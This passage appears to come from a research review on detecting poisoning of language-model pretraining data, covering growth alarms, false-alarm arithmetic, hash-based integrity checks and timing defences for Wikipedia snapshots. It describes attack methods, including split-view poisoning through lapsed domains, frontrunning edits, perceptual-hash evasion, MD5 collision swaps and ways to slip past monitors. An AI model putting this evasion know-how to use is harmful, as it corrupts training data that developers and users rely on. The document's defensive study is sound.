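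Looking at each source separately avoids both problems. Du Pisanie and colleagues review a measure that is the largest relative change in any one share, |pⱼ − qⱼ| / qⱼ. It is 100% for the source whose share doubles, while the share of the rest of the corpus changes by only 2%. Tracking the source's own growth also works. If the corpus had 100 million documents and nothing else changed, the source must have grown from 2 million documents to about 4.1 million, which is a standard score of 14 using the mean and standard deviation from the earlier example. But both methods can cause false alarms for tiny sources, since a site that goes from one page to two has also doubled. Du Pisanie and colleagues note the same drawback for small groups of customers. A monitor would need to pool sources below some minimum size.

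### Signals for particular attacks

Some attacks are easier to detect in a narrower count than in any total. One such count is the number of new hosts under a domain, because a network that publishes in bulk often adds many under one domain. These counts are usually too small for a standard score, and the Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare independent events occur, suits them better. A domain that has added one new host every two months on average should add four or more in a single month only about once in 570 months. The Pravda network added 28 new sections in about five weeks, which would have stood out immediately.

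On sites with accounts, such as code hosts and wikis, an observer can track the share of contributions that comes from new accounts, for example those less than a month old. A campaign that creates accounts and uses them immediately can raise this share. But attackers can also register accounts a year early and leave them idle, so a normal share is only weak evidence that no campaign is under way.

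Near-duplicates can expose a campaign that pastes the same text into many unrelated sites. Before the curation pipeline removes duplicates, the observer must count groups of almost identical documents that span several hosts. This method finds careless copying but misses generated text such as Poison Fountain's, because an attacker with a language model can easily reword a claim thousands of times.

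Text density, the amount of text on a subject relative to the size of the corpus, is the useful measure for detecting belief manipulation. Suppose that 400 documents out of 10 billion discuss a small printer company and an attacker adds 250 more. The corpus grows by 0.0000025%, which a classifier with 24 broad topics would not detect, but coverage of the company grows by 63%. This increase is visible only if someone is already monitoring the company, and an attacker can pick any of millions of subjects.

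An unusually high share of reverted edits on Wikipedia may indicate frontrunning. Suppose that moderators normally revert 8% of edits to the articles next in line for copying. Among 1,000 such edits, an observer would expect about 80 reversions, with a standard deviation of about 8.6 if the edits were independent. If moderators reverted 120, the standard score would be 4.7. In practice, vandals tend to make several bad edits in a row, which widens the normal spread and lowers the score. An observer can calculate the share only after moderators have reviewed the edits, so it can help someone decide whether to use a finished snapshot but cannot keep bad edits out of it.

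### Pages, hosts, owners, topics and languages

The results of each of these tests depend on what the observer counts as one source, as a large content farm in Slovak web text shows. Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026), in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, had an AI agent search for systematic defects in the Slovak part of FineWeb2, a corpus in more than a thousand languages. The Slovak part contains 26.5 million documents from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. In all three of its runs, the agent found the farm, some 1.4 million machine-generated documents (5.32% of the Slovak total) on addresses from the free hosting service Firebase. The farm barely existed before 2022, but in one snapshot from early 2023 it accounted for 38.7% of the Slovak documents.

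Counting by host would have missed most of this. The farm used 2,851 hosts averaging about 500 documents each, and a single host of that size is 0.002% of the Slovak corpus. Many of the hosts were presumably also new, so they had no baseline. Grouping them under the hosting service's two domains makes the growth obvious, but it also combines customers who have nothing to do with each other. A Slovak speaker judged a sample of 19 documents from the group and found five acceptable. Ideally, an observer would group sites by owner, the person or organisation behind them. Registration records, shared layouts and mutual links can suggest common ownership, though a careful attacker can avoid all of them.

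Splitting the data by language made the biggest difference. The farm averaged 0.74% of Slovak documents in the 88 snapshots before the last eight. Against that baseline, a stability index that compares the farm with everything else reaches about 1.7 in the worst snapshot, nearly seven times the threshold for a substantial change. The farm would have gone unnoticed across all languages, because its 1.4 million surviving documents equal about 0.07% of the pages in one recent monthly archive of Common Crawl. An attack on a small language can therefore have a very large effect on that language's models without being noticeable in the crawl as a whole.

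The measured size of a change also depends on whether the observer counts documents or words. The farm's documents averaged 1,011 words, compared with 438 for the corpus, so 5.32% of the documents held 12.3% of the words. Because a model trains on text, a count of documents would have understated the farm's weight by more than half.

A monitor can also follow individual pages and flag an old one that suddenly gains text. A planted comment shows up only at this level, but checking every page requires billions of comparisons. Tracking topics is suited to detecting belief manipulation, because the manipulative documents may come from any host. A monitor can combine several units of measurement. *Differential Data Quality Verification for Partitioned Data* extends Amazon's system by storing measurements for each part of a dataset, such as one region in one month. A monitor of web text could likewise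 store counts for each host and month, then add them up by domain or by language. Each extra unit adds more tests and therefore more false alarms.

### At the source, in the crawl or after filtering

The observer also has to decide at what stage to count. Graf and colleagues estimated that an attacker who posted about 6,500 comments would have about 4,600 left after text extraction and about 250 after filtering. The campaign's share of the data falls much less steeply, because the filters also remove most of the harmless pages with comments. But the observer has fewer examples to work with after filtering, and it is much easier to notice that 4,600 comments resemble each other than to find 250 among billions of documents.

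Counting at the source gives the earliest warning and the most detail. On Wikipedia, an observer can see who made an edit, how old the account is and how quickly someone reverted the edit, all before the next snapshot. Few sources publish that much, and the small sites that supply most web text publish none of it.

The raw crawl covers every host the crawler reached, but its counts also depend on how the crawler selects pages. A limit on pages per site can hide a tarpit's growth, and a harmless site's count can double because the crawler returned and fetched more pages.

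Counts taken after filtering describe what the model will learn from, but they mix changes on the web with changes in the curation pipeline. If two news sites carry the same article, deduplication may keep one site's copy this year and the other's next year, so one source shrinks and the other grows although neither has changed. A stricter quality threshold can also abruptly shift the balance of topics. A fair comparison requires running the same version of the pipeline on both the old and new snapshots.

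Dividing the number of a source's documents left after filtering by the number in the crawl gives a survival rate, which can be compared with its baseline to reveal changes that neither count shows alone. A tarpit operator who added full stops to the generated text, as Zhang, Jiang and colleagues did in their filtering test, would add no pages to the crawl, but the site's survival rate would jump more than fivefold. A site that honestly improved its writing might also show a rise, though probably a less sudden one.

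### Who runs such tests

No published system appears to run alarms of this kind on a pretraining corpus to look for poisoning, though developers may do so privately. The methods are decades old and in everyday use on other data.

Some of that software would need changes. The calculations that let Schelter and colleagues update their measurements with little computation assume that a dataset only gains records, whereas web pages change and disappear. In *Data Validation for Machine Learning*, Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019) argued that monitoring data deserved as much attention as the accuracy of models, since errors in the input can cancel any gain. They were concerned with mistakes, which, unlike attackers, do not adapt to the checks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) do consider attackers in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*. They recommend recording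 the source, author and freshness of every document that an AI application looks up, so that operators notice sudden updates. But they cover only applications already in use and exclude attacks on training.

The closest thing to a growth alarm on a training corpus is a set of tests that Šuppa and colleagues wrote after their audit to improve data quality. They turned each of the agent's seven findings into a rule that selects the affected documents, such as everything on Firebase's two domains. A test fails if the share of selected documents exceeds 1.2 times the share measured in the audit. All the tests together take 0.7 seconds on the 26.5 million documents, because they use only information that the pipeline had already recorded, such as addresses and language scores. They are therefore fast enough to run on every new release.

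The limit of 1.2 times the old share is fixed and doesn't account for how much the share normally varies. It suits a whole corpus, where variation across 96 snapshots averages out, but on a single snapshot ordinary variation can trip all seven tests. Each test also checks for a pattern that somebody has already found. The content farm test correctly fails on the snapshots from about autumn 2022 to early summer 2023, but Šuppa and colleagues wrote it about three years later. FineWeb2's own filters had not removed the farm's pages, which had high language scores and no near-duplicates, and nobody was comparing each snapshot's hosts with those of the previous one.

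## Ordinary growth and false alarms

Websites grow, change owners and adopt new writing tools every day without anyone trying to influence an AI model. Many of these events will set off an alarm for unexpected change, so the alarm's usefulness depends on how common such events are compared with attacks.

### Text that drifts year by year

Filtered web text has changed in more than topic since 2013. Thomas and colleagues pooled each year's snapshots in their three corpora because the number and size of snapshots vary. The median document grew longer in all three: FineWeb-Edu (up to 2025), Nemotron-CC (up to 2024) and DCLM-Baseline (up to 2022). The text also became easier to compress, which generally means its wording was more repetitive or predictable.

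To track changes in meaning, they used embedding models, which turn each document into a list of numbers so that similar documents get similar lists. They averaged the lists for each year and measured how far each average was from the 2013 average. The distance grew almost every year. Within a single corpus, it reached roughly the distance between DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC in 2013, and half the distance between FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline. A decade of drift can therefore change a corpus about as much as switching to another team's filters.

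Some of the drift comes from changes in the crawl, such as when Common Crawl widened its coverage in 2017. Filtering probably explains little of it, because average quality scores in FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline stayed almost constant. AI writing may have sped up the trends, but it cannot be the main cause because they began long before 2022.

The raw crawl drifts too. Visokay and colleagues report that, among pages with enough text to analyse, the share with 300 words or more rose from 49.1% to 54.3% between January 2019 and August 2026, while the share with fewer than 150 words fell from 24.3% to 20.6%. This change was slow, with a population stability index of only about 0.01 for the whole period. Total size varied much more, from 1.11 billion to 2.06 billion analysable pages per crawl, so one snapshot can have nearly twice as many pages as another without anything suspicious having happened.

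### The spread of machine-written text

AI-written text has spread much faster than pages have grown longer. Visokay and colleagues drew 20,000 domains from each of 71 crawls and scored 5.1 million pages with AI detectors. They oversampled well-linked domains, which are rare, and weighted the results to match the whole crawl. Almost nobody published AI text before 2022, so they used crawls from before then to help estimate how often the detectors wrongly flag human writing.

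The share of pages with AI text rose from roughly 11% in January 2025 to 24% in August 2026, almost twice as fast as in the previous two years, when it gained 4.6 percentage points a year. A stability index based on the shares of pages with and without AI text would be about 0.12 for those 19 months, above the lowest customary limit even without an attack.

The change is also uneven, with the two groups of least-linked domains accounting for 79% of the rise. In August 2026 AI text appeared on 32.8% of English-only pages but 17.0% of pages without English, and on 29.5% of .com pages but 5.8% of .gov pages. So it is ordinary for a small English-language shop to start publishing AI text, but more unusual for a county government. A monitor that uses one baseline for both will raise too many alarms about shops and too few about counties.

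*DeGenTWeb* (He, Govindan et al., 2026) presents a method for counting sites that consist almost entirely of generated text. It takes 15 pages of English prose from a site, scores each with the Binoculars detector and classifies the site from the spread of the scores. The detector can misclassify a single page, so judging 15 together cuts errors sharply. The method wrongly flagged about 0.12% of human-written sites and missed about 1.5% of the generated sites that the researchers built as a test.

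They then applied it to 117,069 sites in Common Crawl. Generated text dominated 2.0% of the sites that first appeared there in the second half of 2022, 25.0% of those from the first half of 2025 and 20.9% of those from early 2026. The recent dip may only mean that the detector misses more text from newer models. After the website builder Wix overhauled its AI tool in September 2026, the method recognised none of 67 new Wix sites. The sample leaves out most tiny sites, such as the Louisville dog walker's, because few of them have 15 long pages.

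Many of these sites behave much as an attacker's site would. The researchers ran how-to searches on Bing to study sites that people actually find. Among sites with a steady record from 2020 to 2022, those now dominated by generated text had a median of 2.3 times as many newly archived addresses after ChatGPT's launch as before, compared with 0.7 times for the other sites. Archive captures are an imperfect measure of publishing, but the gap is wide.

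New owners also revive old domains. Of the generated sites that already had an archived page before 2023, about a third had looked unused or had vanished from the archive for several years, compared with about 6% of other sites. CGS.org once belonged to the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies and now hosts generic posts on subjects from the weather to tattoos. Revived sites like these show the same long inactivity, new text and rapid growth that an observer would look for to find poisoners who buy lapsed domains.

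Owners often run several such sites at once. One group of 18 sites shared an advertising account and held more than 290,000 posts, with each site covering a narrow subject such as eggs. About 80% of the generated sites in Common Crawl had a clear financial incentive. A growth alarm would flag the site about eggs as easily as a propaganda site.

### Encyclopedias that grew too fast

Wikipedia's public edit history makes it a good place to see sudden growth with a known explanation. Its second-largest edition, with just over 6 million articles, is in Cebuano, a language of the southern Philippines. *Wikipedia's largest non-English version was created by a bot* (Phiddian, 2025) describes how the Swedish linguist Sverker Johansson produced most of it with Lsjbot, a program that put facts from databases into a few hundred ready-made sentences, which he wrote with help from his wife, a native speaker.

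The edition reached 100,000 articles on 2 February 2013, 150,000 a week later and 300,000 by 17 March. Measured against the invented source in the earlier example, that pace would have a standard score of about 15, three times that of the example's surge. The edition's make-up was also unusual, with about 96% of its articles in 2015 covering living things. Johansson meant well, but Phiddian reports that volunteers found grammatical and factual errors and had too few people to fix them. Lsjbot has been largely inactive since 2021.

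Alshahrani, Haroon and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Corpus Metadata to Detect Template-based Translation*, traced 1.44 million of the Egyptian Arabic Wikipedia's 1.62 million articles to a single account, whose owner had run templates through Google Translate without checking the results. About 46% of the articles were shorter than 50 words. Wikipedia's global administrators withdrew the owner's local administrator rights in 2020.

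Counting bot accounts would have missed the account, because it was registered as a person's. By that measure, the Egyptian edition looked entirely human-made, while the ordinary Arabic edition looked worse because an approved bot had created 29% of its articles. The Egyptian texts were detectable because long phrases recurred in them far more often than in the other Arabic editions.

One person can damage much of a smaller Wikipedia edition without automated tools. *A Survey of Corpora for Germanic Low-Resource Languages and Dialects* (2023) reports that half of the Scots Wikipedia's articles turned out in 2020 to have been created or edited by someone who didn't speak Scots and wrote a parody of it.

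Careful work can also produce fast growth. *Small wikis in the age of AI* (2026), a post on the Wikimedia movement's blog, Diff, reports that articles made with a translation tool across the Wikipedias in Indian languages rose from under 11,000 to 59,641 in three years. Editors delete these articles less often than those written from scratch. The Open Knowledge Association, a group that pays translators, has added about 10,000 more across several languages. Its founder says in Diff's *Ten thousand translated articles* (2026) that translators changed 27% of the AI-drafted text before publishing it. An outside observer who only counts new articles cannot tell this growth from the Egyptian case.

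A new source can also become very large within months. Elon Musk launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by the AI model Grok, in October 2025. By early 2026 it had six million articles, against 7.1 million in the English Wikipedia, according to Meduza's Russian-language news report *Англоязычная «Википедия» запретила писать статьи с помощью искусственного интеллекта* (2026). A developer may have good reasons to leave Grokipedia out of a corpus, but its sudden growth has a known explanation.

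Sources can also shrink for legitimate reasons. Editors of the Tagalog Wikipedia have cut it from about 80,000 articles to half that number to make it easier to maintain. MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025) reports that when Kenneth Wehr took over the Greenlandic edition, he began by deleting nearly everything in it. An alarm for lost content would flag both editions, although their editors were improving the text.

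### A thousand false alarms for four attacks

Suppose a monitor watches 1,000,000 hosts, 5 of which an attacker has poisoned. The alarm catches 80% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean hosts. These are invented numbers, and generous ones for the monitor. It finds 4 of the 5 poisoned hosts and also flags 0.1% of the other 999,995, which is about 1,000. Precision, the share of alarms that point to a real attack, is then

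precision = 4 / (4 + 1,000) ≈ 0.4%

An alarm that wrongly flags only one clean host in a thousand is thus wrong about 249 of every 250 hosts it flags. This happens because the base rate, the share of hosts that are poisoned, is so low. He and Govindan give a milder example for generated text: if 5% of sites were generated and a detector wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, about one in six of its alarms would be false. Generated sites are common enough for a detector to be useful despite its false alarms. Poisoned hosts are presumably very rare, though nobody knows how rare. If there were 500 poisoned hosts instead of 5, about 29% of the hosts the same alarm flagged would be poisoned. If there were none, every alarm would be false.

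The false-alarm rate is also hard to know in advance. An earlier version of the website classifier in *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (He, Govindan and Madhyastha, 2025) sorted all 120 of its test sites correctly, but it wrongly flagged 16 (1.22%) of 1,315 real sites that Common Crawl had visited only before ChatGPT existed. An alarm with that error rate would flag about 12,200 clean hosts in the invented example, and its precision would fall to 0.03%. A few dozen clean examples are too few to measure an error rate of one in a thousand, so the developer of a growth alarm would need to test it on many real histories.

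False alarms also come in batches. An average of 1,000 per snapshot could mean a few hundred in most months and tens of thousands in the month when the crawler changes its coverage or a hosting company moves its customers to new addresses. Alarms that share a cause are quicker to clear than the same number of unrelated ones.

### Adding a second signal

The usual way to raise precision is to require a second signal. Suppose this signal, perhaps a burst of edits just before a snapshot, appears on 1% of clean hosts and on every poisoned one. If it is unrelated to growth, it will also appear on about 10 of the 1,000 clean hosts that the first test flagged. That leaves 4 true alarms and 10 false ones, a precision of about 29%.

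The same calculation is easier to extend in terms of odds, the number of poisoned hosts for each clean one:

odds after a signal = odds before × (share of poisoned hosts that show it / share of clean hosts that show it)

The odds start at about 1 to 200,000. The growth alarm multiplies them by 0.8/0.001, or 800, which gives 1 to 250. The second signal multiplies them by 1/0.01, or 100, which gives 1 to 2.5. A third signal as strong as the second would bring them to 40 to 1, a precision of about 98%.

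The multiplication is valid only if the signals are independent among clean hosts, so that those that grow are no more likely than others to show the second signal. If 30% of the fast-growing clean hosts show it, for example because site owners who publish more also redesign their pages, 300 false alarms remain. If they all show it, the second test removes no false alarms.

| Requirement for an alarm | Clean hosts flagged | Poisoned hosts flagged | Precision |
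|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected growth | 1,000 | 4 | 0.4% |
| Growth and an independent signal that 1% of clean hosts show | 10 | 4 | 29% |
| Growth and a signal that 30% of fast-growing clean hosts show | 300 | 4 | 1.3% |
| Growth and a signal that all fast-growing clean hosts show | 1,000 | 4 | 0.4% |

Machine-written text is a poor second signal because sites that switch to it tend to publish faster. If a fifth of clean hosts consisted mostly of generated text, as He and Govindan found among the newest sites, about 200 false alarms would remain even if growth and generated text were unrelated. If half of the fast-growing clean hosts had switched, 500 would remain and precision would be 0.8%. A change of owner has the same weakness, because people who buy old domains often fill them with generated posts.

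Combining detectors that measure nearly the same thing can increase false alarms. When He and Govindan added Fast-DetectGPT to Binoculars, the share of human sites wrongly flagged rose from 0.12% to 0.30%, although Fast-DetectGPT alone performed about as well as Binoculars. Adding L2D, which has a model rewrite the text, cut the share to 0.04% but took about six times as much computation. Visokay and colleagues did not count the commercial detector Pangram 4 as a separate signal because its errors were too closely correlated with those of the open version they already used.

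Before relying on two signals together, an observer can check whether they are independent by counting the hosts that show both. Nearly all hosts are clean, so nearly all of those counted are false alarms. In the example, the count would be about 10 if the signals were independent. If it is 300, the signals share a cause and the 29% figure is wrong. Timing is a more promising signal to combine with growth, since someone adding old newsletters to a website has no reason to finish an hour before a snapshot.

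Requiring two signals also makes the monitor miss attacks that show only one. If only two of the four poisoned hosts show the second signal, precision falls from 29% to 17%, and the monitor finds two of the five attacks rather than four. An attacker who knows the rule needs to avoid only one of the signals.

### Deletion, delay and small languages

Low precision matters less if alarms are quick to check. The growth alarm flags about a thousand of a million hosts. At ten minutes each, one person could review those in about four working weeks per snapshot, and an AI agent could probably do much of the sorting. Low precision becomes a problem when a developer deletes everything flagged without review. Losing 0.1% of hosts would hardly matter for English, but a growth alarm disproportionately flags sources that are new or catching up.

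If the translated articles in Indian languages, for example, were one source that grew evenly over the three years, its log growth would be about 0.047 a month. Against the invented baseline, with an average of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.05, each month would score only about 0.7, which is not unusual. But the cumulative sum test, which adds up small excesses, would raise an alarm after about 21 months. Keeping flagged months out of the baseline is a sensible precaution against attackers, but it would leave the source under suspicion for as long as it kept growing.

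Filtering text by how it was made would also affect some languages much more than others. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) examined 889 Wikipedia articles for signs that bots or the translation tool had created them, or that bots had done most of the recent editing. It found these signs in 41.5% of the Swahili sample and in 7% or less of the samples from most European editions. According to Diff, Wikipedia articles are the only reference works in the languages of many small wikis.

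Wikipedias in small languages have the weakest defences against bad edits. In May 2026 the Gujarati Wikipedia had about 30,800 articles, 84 active editors and three administrators, so a bad edit may last longer there than on the English Wikipedia. Exempting small languages from alarms would therefore leave some of the easiest targets exposed.

Quarantine addresses the objection about lost data. The developer sets flagged material aside and uses it later if a reviewer finds nothing wrong. Where an older copy of the source exists, the developer can train on that in the meantime. A false alarm then delays the use of good data but doesn't lose it. Experiments by Thomas and colleagues suggest that a short delay does little harm. They trained a separate model of 411 million parameters on each year's text and tested it on the other years. The models' predictions got gradually worse as the gap between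 training and test years widened, especially when the test text was newer. Those models learned from a single year of old text, so holding back a small part of a corpus for a few months should matter far less.

Whether quarantine is worthwhile depends on the ratio of false to true alarms. Let *C* be the cost of missing an attack and *c* the cost of holding back one clean source. With 250 false alarms for every true one, quarantining everything flagged is worthwhile if *C* is more than 250 times *c*. If a missed attack meant repeating a training process that cost $2.75 million, as Olmo 3's did, quarantine would be worthwhile as long as each clean source held back cost less than $11,000. One poisoned host would rarely do so much damage, so the real limit is probably much lower. The same test applies to deletion, but with a larger *c*.

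The calculation doesn't account for who is harmed. A developer barely notices a missing Gujarati source, but Gujarati speakers get a worse model. Material still in quarantine when training begins is also permanently absent from that model, and the queue will be longest for languages that none of the developer's employees can read.

Public records can shorten that queue. Wikipedia tags each article made with its translation tool, so a reviewer could explain most of the growth in the Indian-language editions within minutes, without reading the articles. The articles in the Egyptian Arabic edition came from an ordinary account, so someone who reads the language would have to check them.

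## Checking that collected content has not been altered

An integrity check tests whether content is the same as when it was first recorded, so it can catch a replaced image or an altered sentence that a growth alarm misses. The check only works if somebody kept the original or a fingerprint of it.

### Fingerprints for downloaded files

A cryptographic hash is a fixed-length number calculated from a file. SHA-256, the usual choice, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. The same file always gives the same hash, but even a tiny change to the file gives an unrelated one. In hexadecimal, the hash of "hello" starts with 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" with 185f8db3. Nobody has published a practical way to build a different file with a given SHA-256 hash, and finding one by trial and error would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, a number with 78 digits.

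Carlini and colleagues proposed using hashes to defend against split-view poisoning, in which a web address returns different content to later users than it did to the dataset's maintainer. When the maintainer collects an item *x*, they calculate its hash *h* = H(*x*) and publish *h* next to the address. A user's downloader later fetches *x′* from the same address, calculates H(*x′*) and discards the item unless the two hashes match. Hashes for the five billion images of LAION-5B would take up about 160 gigabytes, whereas the images fill several hundred terabytes. Someone who buys a lapsed domain can still remove its images from the dataset by changing them, but can't replace them with others.

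Of the ten datasets that the researchers first examined, only two small collections of faces, PubFig and FaceScrub, came with hashes of their images. Neither had an official downloader, and for each, only one of the six most popular unofficial scripts checked the hashes. LAION's maintainers had published hashes of the addresses and captions, which could not reveal changes to the images.

The researchers then contacted the maintainers of every affected dataset, and six datasets now include SHA-256 hashes of their images: CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged. The check is optional, so it protects only those who turn it on. Three large datasets released in 2023, after the first version of the paper, still had no hashes when the researchers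 revised the paper in 2024.

### The cost of an exact match

Strict checking discards a lot of harmless data. CC3M had 3.3 million images in 2018, and the researchers had kept the originals. When they downloaded the same addresses again in 2023, 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A user who insisted on exact matches would therefore lose the other 1.8 million, or 62% of the images still available. If the losses were steady over the five years, the usable part of the dataset shrank by about a fifth every year.

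Most of these changes are probably innocent, since websites routinely resize images, crop them, save them in a newer format or upload a sharper version. When the researchers searched for attacks on CC3M, comparing exact hashes instead of general appearance turned up two more domains with changed images and a new registration date. In both cases the original owner had let the registration lapse and then renewed it, and had re-encoded the images.

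A perceptual hash tolerates such changes because it gives similar images similar values. A common one, pHash, shrinks the image, keeps its coarse pattern of light and dark, and reduces that pattern to 64 bits. Two images count as the same if only a few bits differ. The COYO-700M dataset came with hashes of this kind.

The tolerance of perceptual hashes also helps an attacker. A small change to an image changes its perceptual hash only slightly, so an attacker can keep adjusting a poisoned image, checking whether each change moves the hash closer to the target, until it is close enough to pass. With SHA-256, every attempt gives an unrelated result, so the attacker can't tell whether they are getting closer. Carlini and colleagues cite several demonstrations that attackers can fool perceptual hashes and conclude that switching to them would not meaningfully prevent the attack.

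Checks that accept near-copies of text can also miss malicious edits. Suppose a checker accepts a page if its word sequences overlap with the original's by at least 80%, the threshold that Olmo 3's developers used to group near-copies. An attacker could add up to a quarter of the page's length in new text and still pass. The planted comments in the experiment by Graf and colleagues averaged about 37 words, and a comment of that length would pass on any page longer than roughly 150 words. Changing one date or swapping "larger" for "smaller" would pass on almost any page.

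### What a matching hash proves

If H(*x′*) = *h*, then *x′* is the same file that somebody hashed. The match is not evidence that the file was accurate or harmless when it was hashed, and anything an attacker put into it before then will pass every later check. A mismatch shows only that the file has changed.

It therefore matters when the maintainer calculates the hash. Some of COYO-700M's domains had lapsed before the dataset was released. Hashes calculated while collecting the images protect against anyone who buys such domains before publication, but hashes calculated on the day of publication would match whatever the new owners were serving by then. If nobody kept LAION-400M's original images, its hashes presumably come from a later download, and any image that an attacker had replaced before then now has a valid hash.

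The choice of hash function also matters, because researchers have long been able to produce two different files with the same hash using the older MD5 function. A site owner could prepare such a pair, show the maintainer the harmless file, and serve the other to everyone who came later.

### Random order and a day's delay

A hash does not help against frontrunning, in which an attacker edits a Wikipedia article just before it is copied into a snapshot, because the first recorded copy already contains the bad edit. Carlini and colleagues proposed two defenses that would require the edit to survive longer to be included in the snapshot.

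One is to copy the articles in random order. The attacker then has to keep the edit in place until some unknown moment during the copying. If moderators take Δ on average to undo a bad edit and the copying lasts *T*, the formula is

share of articles protected ≈ 1 − Δ / *T*

On the English Wikipedia Δ was about 2.5 hours, so spreading the copying evenly over 24 hours would protect about 89.5% of articles.

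Individual edits vary widely around the average. Half of the edits that moderators revert last five minutes or less, and an edit that lasts five minutes has about a 0.35% chance of being present at a random moment in the day. About a tenth last longer than a day. An attacker who made one of those just as the copying began would be certain to get it into the snapshot, and such edits account for nearly all of the remaining risk. The formula also implies little protection for small Wikipedia editions, which take much less than a day to copy, unless the curator spreads the copying out. An attacker with many accounts could weaken the defence further by restoring the edit each time a moderator removed it.

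The other proposal is for the curator to copy an article, wait a day, and then apply to the copy any corrections that moderators have made in the meantime. Moderators have caught 50% of bad edits after five minutes and 90% after a day. These percentages count only edits that somebody eventually reverted, since the researchers could not identify bad edits that nobody reverted.

Copying the article again a day later would bring in new unreviewed edits. The curator can apply corrections only from trusted moderators, because otherwise an attacker could use the waiting period to delete accurate text. Using both defences would help less than the two figures suggest, since an edit that survives for several days gets past both.

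A developer can get much the same effect without Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, by using the complete edit history. For each article, the developer takes the last version that was at least a day old and that nobody had reverted by the end of the history. *WPTokens* (2026), a dataset for studying how editors regulate the French Wikipedia, shows how to find reversions automatically by comparing hashes of article versions. If a version has the same SHA-1 hash as one of the 15 versions before it, somebody has restored the earlier text, and the versions in between count as reverted. Leaving out these versions removes the vandalism along with its repair. The method misses vandalism that an editor fixes by hand while improving something else, because the new hash matches no earlier version.

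Reversions also don't reliably show who was right. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (2025), which describes a vandalism detector for Wikidata, Wikimedia's database of facts, excludes editors' reversions of their own work because these rarely indicate vandalism. It also excludes edit wars, in which two sides keep undoing each other's changes. Half of the reverted edits in these wars are attempts to remove vandalism, which software has trouble identifying. A script that always trusted the latest reversion could therefore restore the vandal's text.

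Developers lose little by waiting for Wikipedia's corrections. Olmo 3's Wikipedia text was more than two years old when the model came out, which left time to apply many months of corrections rather than one day's. A longer wait would matter most for small editions such as the Gujarati one. Even a long wait would not remove edits that reviewers accept. *Small edits, large models* (2026) examined how the Wikipedia edits of an animal-welfare group, the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, influenced language models. These edits were factual, complied with Wikipedia's policies and had survived normal review. They were advocacy, not an attack, but a patient attacker could add subtly false statements in the same way.

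### Wikipedia's snapshots since the warning

Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the frontrunning weakness before the paper came out. Wikimedia has since rebuilt much of its snapshot system, but it does not appear to have adopted either of the timing defences.

Wikimedia decided in January 2026 to publish a new set of exports and stop producing mid-month snapshots, according to *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), an entry in Phabricator, its public task tracker. The English Wikipedia used to have two snapshots a month, so attackers now have half as many to target. The new exports replace the old files that contain every page or every past version. The old system still produces a separate file of current articles, and the engineers have no plan to remove it. When the old system copied the English Wikipedia in September 2025, its files still covered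 consecutive ranges of article numbers, so the order was not random.

The new exports come from a stored table that collects edits as they happen. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Reconciliation mechanism to detect and fetch missing/mismatched revisions* describes a daily comparison of the table's most recent entries with copies of Wikipedia's own database, and a monthly comparison of the entire history. These comparisons find versions that the system missed or recorded wrongly. They don't catch vandalism, because it is in the database too. Exporting from a table may remove the need to go through live articles one at a time. That would make the old predictions useless, but if every article had the same cut-off time, an attacker would need to know only that time.

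Wikimedia also improved its hashes by switching from MD5 and SHA-1 to SHA-256 for the new files, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025). Other organisations host copies of the snapshots, and users can use the hashes to check that a copy matches what Wikimedia published.

A matching hash does not show that Wikimedia published the right file, as a fault in September 2025 demonstrated. *20250901 enwiki dump is triple the normal size* (OloffTheMeta, 2025) reported that one of the files for the English Wikipedia was about 75 gigabytes, three times its normal size. Another user found that one of the hash lists had shrunk from 124 kilobytes to 476 bytes. An engineer found that the job that joins the pieces of the snapshot had run four times, and suspected that each run had added its output to the previous run's. The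 pieces themselves were intact. A size check would have caught the fault immediately, but a hash check would have passed if the hash had been computed from the oversized file.

Developers can make their collection times unpredictable by using Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial service, which offers snapshots on a schedule the customer chooses and a live stream of every change. An attacker has no obvious way to learn a private schedule, and a developer who follows the stream can wait as long as they like before accepting each edit.

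### Making sure everyone gets the same dataset

All of these checks work only if the list of hashes is trustworthy. An attacker who took over a maintainer's account could send one developer an altered dataset with a matching list of hashes. The developer's checks would all pass, and other users would see nothing wrong with their own copies.

Carlini and colleagues suggest preventing this with a transparency log, a public record where the operator can add entries but nobody can change or remove them without others noticing. Web browsers already rely on such logs for certificates, the digital documents that vouch for a website's identity. Because every certificate is logged, a site's owner can spot one that somebody else obtained in the site's name. For a dataset, each entry would contain an address, its caption and the hash of its content.

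Users need not download the whole log to check it. The log's operator hashes the entries, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the root, remains. With four entries, the calculation is

root = H( H(*h*₁, *h*₂), H(*h*₃, *h*₄) )

To show that the third entry is in the log, the operator gives the user *h*₄ and H(*h*₁, *h*₂). The user calculates *h*₃ from their own copy of the entry, combines it with these two values and checks that the result equals the published root. Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof, so a log of five billion entries would need 33 hashes, which take up about one kilobyte.

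Two developers who have the same root have the same dataset, and changing a single caption for one of them would give a different root. This works only if users compare the roots they have received, since an operator could otherwise show each user a different log. Carlini and colleagues recommend a similar record for the software that downloads datasets, because one altered version of a popular program could poison many people's copies of the data. No training dataset appears to have such a log yet. A log would expose a maintainer who gave users different versions of the dataset, but not poison that everybody received. After someone discovered poison, the log could still show exactly which entries were in the dataset and when.

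### Web pages with no trusted original

Most web text has no trusted version from which to compute a reference hash. A developer can confirm that a file matches the one Common Crawl published, but Common Crawl does not vouch for the pages in it. Carlini and colleagues point out that the open web also lacks moderators who could approve changes, and that a page can change by any amount between visits. Developers can therefore only judge which text deserves less trust.

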